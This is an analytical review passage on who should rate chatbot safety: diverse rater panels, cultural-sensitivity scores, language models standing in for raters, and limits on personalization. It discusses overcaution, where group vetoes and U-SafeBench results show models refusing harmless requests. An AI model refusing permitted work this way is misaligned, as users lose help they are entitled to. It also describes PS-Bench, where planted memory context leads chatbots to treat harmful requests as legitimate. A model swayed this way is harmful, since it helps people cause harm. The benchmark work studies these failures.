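Large panels are more realistic for a small test set. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used DICES-350 ratings to simulate two models, one of which gave random answers 30% of the time. 1,000 ratings could be enough to tell the models apart by comparing whole label distributions, and 100 raters on each of ten conversations worked best. Telling them apart by accuracy against majority labels needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation.

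Ten conversations cannot cover the many ways a chatbot might cause harm, so a real test set would have to be larger. The best number of raters also depends on the data. For a set of toxic comments, one rater per comment worked best for measuring accuracy.

### Reserving seats for likely objectors

*Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-step method that makes sure particular groups are on the panel, and simulates it with the existing DICES-350 ratings.

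The method starts with a pilot in which about 120 people rate 50 conversations. DICES already records the type of harm in each conversation, such as a religious attack or a crime. For each type, the researchers find the demographic group that most often answered "unsafe". They then draw only five raters for each of the other 300 conversations, including at least three from the group strictest about that type of harm.

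In the simulation, a conversation counted as unsafe if at least 10% of all raters called it unsafe. The small panel flagged it if any of its five members called it unsafe. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| Result | Five random raters | At least three from the strictest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe conversations flagged | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Flagged conversations that were unsafe | 96.5% | 96.3% |
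| Safe conversations wrongly flagged | 35% | 38% |

The method used 7,500 ratings instead of the 42,000 needed for every rater to rate every conversation. The pilot has a fixed size and accounts for 6,000 of the 7,500, so the percentage of ratings saved grows with the dataset. For 100,000 conversations, the same pilot plus five ratings per conversation would take about 4% of the ratings needed for everyone to rate everything.

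The high precision is less impressive than it looks, because 92% of the conversations counted as unsafe under the 10% rule. Flagging every conversation would have given a precision of 92% and missed no unsafe ones. The gain in recall may also come from choosing stricter people. Giving the three seats to the strictest individuals in the pilot, whatever their group, would test this. The scoring counted objections from any 10% of raters, so it doesn't show whether the panels caught more of the objections specific to one group.

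Reserved seats also distort the label distribution. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the pool, and 80% of its members object to a reply, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 35% of the whole pool objects, but a panel with three members of the group and two outsiders would show 60% on average. A developer training on soft labels would have to weight the group's ratings at 10% and the outsiders' at 90%, and the estimate would then depend heavily on the two outsiders.

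### What raters from one part of the world overlook

All the DICES-350 raters lived in the US, so a pilot with them cannot show what people elsewhere would object to. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) searched for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their demographic traits. It found 1,062 candidates by following citations from well-known datasets and searching conference papers. Only eight qualified, and none had a pool of raters balanced by both culture and demographics.

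To compare cultures, they used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The map places each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Countries with similar values and history form a cultural zone. The Latin American zone, for example, includes the Philippines.

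Saakyan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to test whether adding a rater's cultural zone improved predictions based on demographic traits. It did in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were DIVE and a hate speech dataset called NLPositionality, which had 97% of its raters in one zone.

The improvement was small. Adding the zone reduced the remaining variation between raters by an average of 4.6% across all eight datasets, and by only about 1% in two of the six successful cases. Two of the other successful cases did not record ethnicity, so the zone may partly stand in for it there. In DICES-990, the comparison is between raters living in the US and India, who may differ in more than their values.

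### A score for culturally sensitive items

An effect that is small on average can still matter a great deal for particular items. To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants, one of which contains countries with traditional and survival values. They call an item culturally sensitive if most people in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. Without raters from that quadrant, the item would be labeled safe.

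Suppose n raters from quadrant *q* judged an item and k of them called it unsafe. The score uses two formulas:

H_q = P(θ_q > 0.5), where θ_q follows Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

S_q = H_q × the product of (1 − H_r) over every other quadrant *r*

θ_q is the unknown share of people in the quadrant who would call the item unsafe. The Beta distribution shows which shares are plausible after the votes, assuming that all shares were equally likely beforehand. H_q is the probability that a majority in the quadrant would call the item unsafe, and S_q is the probability that a majority would do so in this quadrant but in no other. An item is culturally sensitive if S_q is above 0.5 for one quadrant. A quadrant needs at least three raters to count, and they cannot all share the same gender or age group.

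One example is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular countries with self-expression values did. H is 0.984 for the first quadrant and 0.002 for the second, so the score is about 0.98.

| Dataset | What people rated | Culturally sensitive items | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
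| DIVE | AI-generated images | 123 of 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 130 of 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 174 of 1,562 | 11.1% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 485 of 4,453 | 10.9% |
| Severity | Descriptions of harmful topics | 2 of 66 | 3.0% |

NLPositionality had only nine usable items, one of which was sensitive. The researchers describe the overall result as a false negative rate of about 10%, but their percentages are shares of all the items. The figure would be higher as a share of the unsafe items alone.

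Some of the flagged items are probably due to chance. Suppose two quadrants have ten raters each, and 40% of people in both would call an item unsafe. The rule marks the item as sensitive if at least six raters object in one quadrant and at most four in the other. The chance of that is about 21%, or about 1% if only 20% of people would object. Shuffling the raters among the quadrants, as the GRASP researchers did with demographic groups, would show how many flagged items to expect by chance. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the overall share of flagged items falls to about 3%.

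Recruiting people from the missing quadrant may not be enough to catch these items. If they make up a quarter of the raters, a majority vote will usually still pass an item that only they consider unsafe. The developer also has to look at each quadrant's ratings separately, or lower the share of objections needed to flag an item.

### Surrogate raters are better at averages than at differences

By 2024, language models could predict the average safety rating fairly well. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 rate the DICES-350 conversations. Its safe-or-unsafe ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of 112 people who called each conversation unsafe. That correlation was higher than for about 81% of the individual raters, although those raters were giving their own opinions and not trying to predict the average.

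Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether White raters or another ethnic group had found each conversation more unsafe, and its answers had almost no correlation with the measured differences. Noisy data may be part of the reason. With about 25 raters in each group, two groups with identical views would typically differ by about 14 percentage points on a conversation by chance.

GPT-4 also rated 27 conversations safe that most human raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on subjects such as medicine or law. Replacing the raters with GPT-4 would have lost their more cautious view of such advice.

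Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, explain why a model can be good at averages. If k raters, human or artificial, each estimate a group's average opinion, the expected squared error of their combined estimate is:

error = bias² + cV + (1 − c)V / k

V measures how much individual estimates vary, and c is the correlation between their errors. Adding raters reduces only the last term. A language model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its V is small and most of its error is bias, which asking it again can't remove. A few randomly chosen members of the group give an unbiased but very noisy estimate.

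The researchers tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group it concerned. When a model estimated what share of women would find a comment toxic, a single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. This would be useful where a developer can afford only a few ratings, but an average of so few labels is imprecise. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the share among five randomly chosen women will typically differ from that figure by 22 percentage points.

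On DICES-350, the model's error grew as the groups became narrower or less common. Part of the increase may come from the human averages used as the correct answers, which are unreliable when they include only a few people. But in the study of online comments, people predicted the differences between men's and non-binary people's judgments better than most models did. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend human raters for small or very specific groups, which a random panel is most likely to miss.

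### Describing a group to the model

Developers often try to get a group's view by describing the group in the prompt. The DIVE researchers did this with a small Gemma model, which rated images under the same instructions as the human raters. Without a description, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.024 with people's ratings. Giving it the rater's gender, age and ethnicity raised the correlation to 0.23, and adding examples didn't raise it further. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.23 means the model and a person put two images in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

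The correlation rose by about the same amount for every group. For Black raters it went from 0.009 to 0.217, and for White raters from 0.029 to 0.235. Telling the model to answer as a person may have improved its ratings regardless of which group the prompt described. A developer could check this by giving the model the wrong group's description.

In a later test, such descriptions sometimes made predictions worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with people who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of online comments. It measured how closely each model's predicted distribution over five answers matched a group's real distribution, with 1 as a perfect match. Without a description, the models' predictions were closest to the answers of White and college-educated raters.

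Descriptions helped base models, which have had no post-training. For models trained to follow instructions, descriptions made the predicted ratings match those of Black, Asian and female raters less closely, especially on offensiveness. The match with Black raters fell by 0.074, as much as if 30% of the predicted ratings had moved one point further from the real ones. The next table shows the average offensiveness ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

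| Group | Real difference from the overall average | Change caused by the description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian raters | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the whole pool did, but the models gave higher ratings when told to answer as women. The models seem to have relied on a stereotype about who takes offence. This is consistent with the improvement in DIVE, because a rank correlation isn't affected by whether all the ratings are too high. The researchers left out DICES because it uses a different scale, so they did not test chatbot safety.

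Surrogate raters have similar problems on other topics. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups' answers to questions from 20 datasets. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every answer the same probability. Training to follow instructions improved predictions when people mostly agreed but worsened them when people were divided. The score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

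Models trained on real ratings have not reliably stood in for raters either. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, and prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict whether each cultural quadrant would consider an item unsafe. On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe", but none did so consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. The researchers conclude that such models should not replace human raters, but they did not test the largest models.

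A person's own ratings may be a better starting point than a description, as they were in PluriHarms, but collecting them still requires people.

### When every rater is a language model

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) introduced *Demo-SafetyBench*, a benchmark that uses no human ratings. Each of its 43,050 entries pairs a prompt with a demographic profile. Most of the prompts come from DICES, and a language model wrote the rest. The total equals 350 conversations multiplied by 123 raters, so many entries probably repeat a DICES conversation with a different rater's profile. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, rated how unsafe each prompt was given the profile.

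Naseem and colleagues report a reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o, out of a maximum of 1. They measure reliability as the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between topics such as violence and privacy. A model that gave every prompt about violence the same score, however mild or severe the prompt, would do very well on this measure.

They also treat low demographic sensitivity as a strength. They define it as the average squared difference between each group's mean score and the overall mean, and report 0.119 for GPT-4o. But the group means they list for this model range only from 0.36 to 0.46, which would give a value well below 0.01. Even a correct value would be hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the profiles would score 0 and still be wrong about at least one group whenever real groups disagree about a prompt.

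The benchmark can show whether a model's scores change with the profile and whether different models agree, but not whether people with those profiles would give the same ratings. Comparing the models' scores with the original DICES ratings can't show this either, because people rated the chatbot's replies and the models scored only the prompts.

### Finding the items that need more people

Surrogate raters may be more useful for choosing which items to pay people to rate. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned the same two small models to distinguish the 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3 from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72, only slightly better than the score of about 0.67 it would have gotten by flagging every comment.

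The test also had equal numbers of safe and sensitive comments, while only 11% of the comments in D3 are sensitive. A classifier that catches 72% of the sensitive comments and wrongly flags 28% of the others would select about a third of the dataset, and about a quarter of the selected comments would be sensitive. By sending only that third to a larger panel, a developer would reach 72% of the sensitive comments at a third of the cost. The classifier would probably flag plainly unsafe comments too, since training on sensitive comments also helped models recognise those.

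*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with more raters for items likely to divide people and fewer for items on which they are likely to agree. Its models predicted the spread of ratings from the text with moderate success. But they often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, so the most divisive items could end up with too few raters. A developer could reduce this risk by also sending the larger panel a random sample of the items that weren't predicted to be divisive.

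### Giving raters replies that differ

Careful recruitment achieves little if raters must choose between nearly identical replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, their choices cannot show this difference.

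Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to represent different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values. That range covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

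Developers usually create candidate replies by sampling a model several times with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such replies included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, so a person with those values usually had none to choose. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values.

Their remedy is to have one model write all four replies together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

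They then tested whether models could learn a particular set of values from these replies. GPT-4o chose whichever reply better matched the target value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices using several methods, including DPO. GPT-4o also judged whether the trained models matched the value better than the originals did. With ordinary sampling, the trained models won only about half of the comparisons, even when the candidate replies came from 21 different models. With the new sampling method, they won about 70% to 90%.

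This is good evidence that the choice of replies limits what a model can learn. But GPT-4o applied one value consistently in each test, so the experiment does not show how well a model would learn from raters who disagree, or whether people would prefer the resulting model.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same replies, though Kohli's results suggest that ten people are too few to identify the contested ones.

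To use this method for safety, a developer would need to ask for replies that differ in caution as well as in values. Four refusals that give different moral reasons would not show whether raters wanted a refusal at all. For the joke about religion, a useful set would include the original joke, a milder one and a refusal. A model with strong safety training may decline to write the riskier versions, and the developer would then need another model or a person to write them.

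## Which safety questions should depend on raters' opinions?

Raters' opinions deserve more weight when harm depends on how people experience a reply, and less when it depends on facts that raters may not know. How people react to a joke about religion, for example, is a large part of its harm. But even a large and diverse group would be a poor guide to whether a chatbot should explain how to grow a deadly virus, because most of its members could not judge the danger.

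### Three premises and their objections

The case for using diverse opinions assumes that people sincerely differ about harm. The strongest objection is that some harms are matters of fact. If a chatbot recommends a painkiller dose and 60% of raters call the reply safe, their votes don't affect whether the dose damages the liver. The gap between expert and crowd ratings in DICES may partly reflect differences in knowledge of such facts.

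But facts rarely settle the whole question. A pharmacist can estimate that a dose would harm one person in 10,000, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's written rules for chatbots, argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects such as mathematics but does not determine how to trade one value against another. A developer can therefore ask experts how likely and how serious a harm is, and ask a wider group how much risk to accept.

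The second premise is that a single label favours some people's views without justification. But majority voting is justified in part because it counts everyone equally and overrules the fewest people. Some views also deserve less weight than others. Suppose most raters call an insult harmless because they despise its target. The majority label would reproduce their prejudice, and a soft label would preserve it in proportion to their numbers. Minorities can be prejudiced too, for example if a group objects to any reply that treats gay couples as normal. A developer who keeps every rating therefore still has to judge the reasons behind them. The premise is more convincing if it claims only that the number of votes is not enough to justify a reply that affects some people much more than others.

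The third premise is that the people affected by a chatbot should have a say in its behaviour. Paid raters are a poor substitute for a democratic body. They are unelected and unaccountable, and the developer chooses the participants, the questions and the method of combining answers. Many of the people affected never rate a reply or use the chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a public survey, acknowledges concerns about legitimacy. It also notes that participants judged examples in isolation, without weighing trade-offs such as access to erotica against children's safety.

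Ratings can still be useful evidence even when they should not decide the question. A religious believer who explains why a joke is demeaning may tell the developer something that no expert had noticed. The developer is still responsible for the decision and cannot justify it just by citing the raters' opinions.

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between the public and experts. Members of the public set broad objectives, and experts turn them into rules for the model. In a case study on mental health, about 96% of the public agreed with the objectives, and scores based on the experts' rules correlated at 0.84 with human experts' assessments. This division is sensible where facts and values mix, but people can agree that a chatbot should protect those in distress and still disagree about what it should refuse to tell them. The experts who write the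 rules would then be making some of the value judgments.

### Four cases

The table shows what four approaches would probably do in four situations. "Averaging" means following the overall balance of raters' opinions.

| Request | Expert rules | Averaging | Protecting the worst-off group | Personalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | Refuse everyone | Refuse obvious requests but miss technical ones | Refuse, if possible victims count as a group | Might help a user who gives a plausible reason |
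| Support for a false medical claim | Correct the claim | Give popular errors some weight | Depends on whether illness or feeling dismissed counts as the harm | Might tell believers what they want to hear |
| Self-harm methods, from an unknown user | Withhold methods and offer support | Might give methods if most raters feel safe with them | Withhold methods and offer support | Has no information to use |
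| A joke about religion | Block clear abuse, but leave mild jokes uncertain | Write the joke or a milder one | Write a milder one or decline | Write it for users who enjoy such jokes |

Biological and nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a fixed rule. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits any help with creating them, and neither users nor outside developers can override this. Averaging raters' judgments would usually also lead a model to refuse an obvious request. But 95% of raters might see a question about growing bacteria as routine laboratory work, and a soft label would then teach the model that it was 95% safe. Methods that protect the worst-off group compare groups of raters or users, so they may leave out the victims of an attack.

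Personalization fails because the chatbot cannot check a user's story and a single mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask for such instructions is able and willing to use them. A chatbot that answered a million people would help about ten who could and would use the instructions.

Suppose 20% of raters wrongly believe that the measles vaccine causes autism. A model that matched the spread of opinion would repeat the error to one in five users who asked about it. Personalization could be worse, since it might confirm the belief for users who already hold it. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, so a user's apparent beliefs should not change the facts the model gives.

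Expert rules are better suited to this case, although specialists can disagree and medical advice can change. A good rule would have the chatbot describe that uncertainty. Raters could still help choose a tone that persuades people without insulting them. That may be difficult, because OpenAI found that public preferences differed from its rules on criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, among other areas.

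In the third case, the person asking about self-harm methods might be a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. OpenAI requires its models to withhold suicide methods and direct the person to help. It applies the same caution to less direct signs, and one of its examples is a user who has lost their job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy rope.

We can adapt the threshold formula for classifiers to this case by replacing the share of raters who object with the share of users at risk. Suppose a detailed answer does 100 times as much harm to a person in danger as withholding it does to anyone else. Withholding is then better if more than one in 101 people who ask, or about 1%, is in danger. Ratings don't provide either number, but clinicians can help estimate the risks, and people who have had suicidal thoughts can say which replies would have helped them and which would have felt cold.

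Diverse ratings are most useful for judging the joke. OpenAI prohibits content that demeans people because of their religion, but the ten raters disagree about whether this joke demeans believers. An expert applying the rule would have to rely on someone's reaction, and might as well include believers' reactions.

Personalization does not solve this problem, because the person who asks for the joke is usually not the person it mocks. The user may enjoy it and then post it where believers will read it. Averaging could harm humour by selecting the milder joke, which had the highest Borda count in the earlier example. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

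### What a veto would cost

A developer could try to protect everyone by blocking any reply that some group finds unsafe. Suppose there are five groups, and a majority of each group objects to 20% of replies. If the groups all object to the same replies, the rule blocks 20% of replies. If no two groups object to the same reply, it blocks all of them. If their objections are independent, a reply survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the rule blocks about 67%.

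| Replies blocked if | Same objections | Independent objections | No overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any group objects | 20% | 67% | 100% |
| At least two groups object | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| At least three groups object | 20% | 6% | 0% |

Most groups object to the worst replies, so real objections probably overlap, and the true figure for the first row is likely below 67%. But that figure would rise as the developer recognised more groups. With ten groups and independent objections, the rule would block 89% of replies.

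Requiring two groups to object saves most of the replies but removes the protection that motivated the veto, because a reply that demeans only one group would pass. It might work better to let each group block replies only on subjects that directly concern it. If those subjects made up 10% of replies for each group, a 20% objection rate would block at most 10% of all replies. Someone would have to match subjects to groups, as with simulated juries.

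A veto leads to over-refusal because the chatbot usually has to replace a blocked reply with a refusal or a vaguer answer. The rule counts objections to the reply but not to the refusal. On a question about abortion, one group might object to a factual answer and another to being denied one. If both could veto, the chatbot could neither answer nor refuse. OpenAI treats some refusals as failures. In one of its examples, a chatbot would break the rules by refusing to write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful.

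### Different risks for different people

Disagreement among raters is also a poor measure of vulnerability. Two people can agree that a chatbot should never endanger anyone's life and still need different answers about fasting, if one of them has an eating disorder. Equally vulnerable people can disagree about what the chatbot should do. Someone with an eating disorder may want exact calorie limits because of the illness, and training on that preference would then make the chatbot more dangerous for them.

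*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models adapt to risks that depend on the user. It has 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,936 pairs of a profile and a request. In 1,507 pairs, an answer would be safe for most people but risky for that user. One example is a question about how long a person can go without eating, asked by someone with an eating disorder. The other 429 pairs combine such requests with a harmless profile.

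The researchers gave each tested model the profile and the request, and another model judged whether the tested model refused. The safety score is the share of risky requests the tested model refused, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless requests it answered.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 69.5% |
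| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listing the user's risks first | 83.5% | 74.6% |

Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest, refused about 30% of them. Asking it to first list what it should avoid telling the specific user improved both its safety and its helpfulness. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the same instruction raised safety only from 21.3% to 28.0% and slightly lowered helpfulness. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

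The benchmark also includes contested value judgments. A model passes only if it refuses, so a careful answer that explains the risk counts as a failure. In one example, a user with depression asks a shopping assistant to buy margarita ingredients. Alcohol may well worsen depression, but many people would say the decision belongs to the user. Medical evidence can identify who is at risk, but it does not show how far a chatbot should overrule an adult.

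In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of replies instead of counting refusals. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, relationships and money. In a typical scenario, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Models answered each question with and without details such as the user's age, mental health and emotional state. The details raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

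The increase in the score probably overstates how much harm the details would prevent, because the score combines sensitivity to risk with empathy and how well the reply fits the user's circumstances. A model that isn't given these circumstances can hardly fit its reply to them, so its reply would score lower even if the advice were safe.

Both benchmarks also supply information that a real chatbot often lacks. In and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the model knows the user's profile. Wu and colleagues built a system that asks for the most useful details first and decides when it has enough to answer. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and improved safety scores by 31.6% over the same models without it. Asking questions seems reasonable for relationship advice, but a person in crisis may not answer truthfully, or at all.

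### Limits on personalization

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) proposed three layers of control. National and international rules would set limits that nobody could change. The chatbot's provider could add its own restrictions, and users could adjust the chatbot's behaviour within both sets of limits. They argued that this could serve people better than training on everyone's average preference, but warned that personalisation could reinforce users' biases, deepen polarisation and threaten privacy.

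Under this scheme, the weapon would fall in the outer layer and the style of a joke in the inner one. Medical claims and self-harm are harder to place, because laws on medical claims differ between countries and a provider could reasonably set stricter rules on self-harm than the law requires. The scheme shows who would decide at each level, but a legislature or company would still need a way to choose its limits.

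OpenAI has a similar hierarchy, although the company sets the outer limits. In its own products, personalization may override only the lowest level of its rules, called guidelines, which cover things like tone and style. A user's history can therefore make the chatbot more casual, but it should not make it give instructions for building a weapon.

Later research gives a reason for such a limit. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces PS-Bench, a test of chatbots that remember earlier conversations. The researchers added harmless conversations about an ongoing theme in the user's life to the chatbot's memory, and rewrote harmful requests to suit the user's background. Such context can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For example, a chatbot that remembers months of talk about gardening might assume a question about poison is about pests.

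Personal information can make a chatbot too permissive as well as more cautious. A developer could let this information increase the chatbot's caution but never reduce it. This would prevent the failure in PS-Bench, but people who disclosed an illness would get fewer answers than people who hid it. Some would learn to hide their illness, and the chatbot would lack the information it needs to protect them.

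Wu and Bodhwani argue that predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in the wider population. A chatbot could please every user who asks for a joke about religion while ignoring the views of the believers it mocks. Personalization is therefore best suited to choices that mainly affect the user, such as how bluntly to discuss a diagnosis.

Age is one kind of vulnerability, and OpenAI already has separate rules for it. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. OpenAI says that users known to be under 18 get extra care around self-harm, body image, disordered eating and dangerous activities, and that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. These differences reflect what could harm teenagers, regardless of teenagers' own opinions.

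### What developers do now

Companies set their main safety rules internally. OpenAI reports that any employee can suggest changes to the Model Spec, that dozens have written parts of it, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. It also uses public feedback but does not give the public a binding vote.

Anthropic tested a more direct form of public input in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024). The researchers collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on other people's. They turned the results into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. The model trained on it showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on other tasks.

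This gave the public influence over the rules, but the model still learned from a single constitution. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a document already combines people's preferences, and that someone must decide what to do when its principles conflict. Lower bias also does not show that the people who disagreed about the principles would approve of the model.

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each prompt in a set, mostly on subjects where people's values differ. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the rules, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, which could explain some of the agreement.

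The researchers used the disagreements to propose changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change higher-level rules, so public opinion had the least influence on the strictest prohibitions. The project focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research. OpenAI included clarifications from the project in its September 2025 update.

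*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that looked more closely at why people disagreed, published about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this), and could add their own. One version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while a shorter version has up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that should be compatible with each other. The researchers concede that the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views.

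Combining opinions neutrally is hard, as the method of scoring replies shows. In the full version, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one that received the same rating from a single person. Each criterion that a participant wrote was rated only by that participant, so concerns the researchers had not anticipated started at a disadvantage.

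Even the shorter lists contain criteria that can conflict. For a parent who wanted help discussing the family's beliefs about being gay, one criterion required a neutral reply without personal opinions. Another required the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support the second criterion, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would not consider that affirmation neutral.

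In tests on pairs of new replies, people preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs, so they predicted the group's overall preference better than individual choices. Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. They warn that a model trained to maximise the scores could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially or amplify harmful ones.

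OpenAI updated its rules again in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false premises and relationships with teenagers, but its summary of the update does not mention new public input.

No major developer appears to have disclosed training a released chatbot on the distribution of raters' answers. Some may do so privately, since OpenAI says its public rules do not describe its whole training process. But Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems used majority labels.
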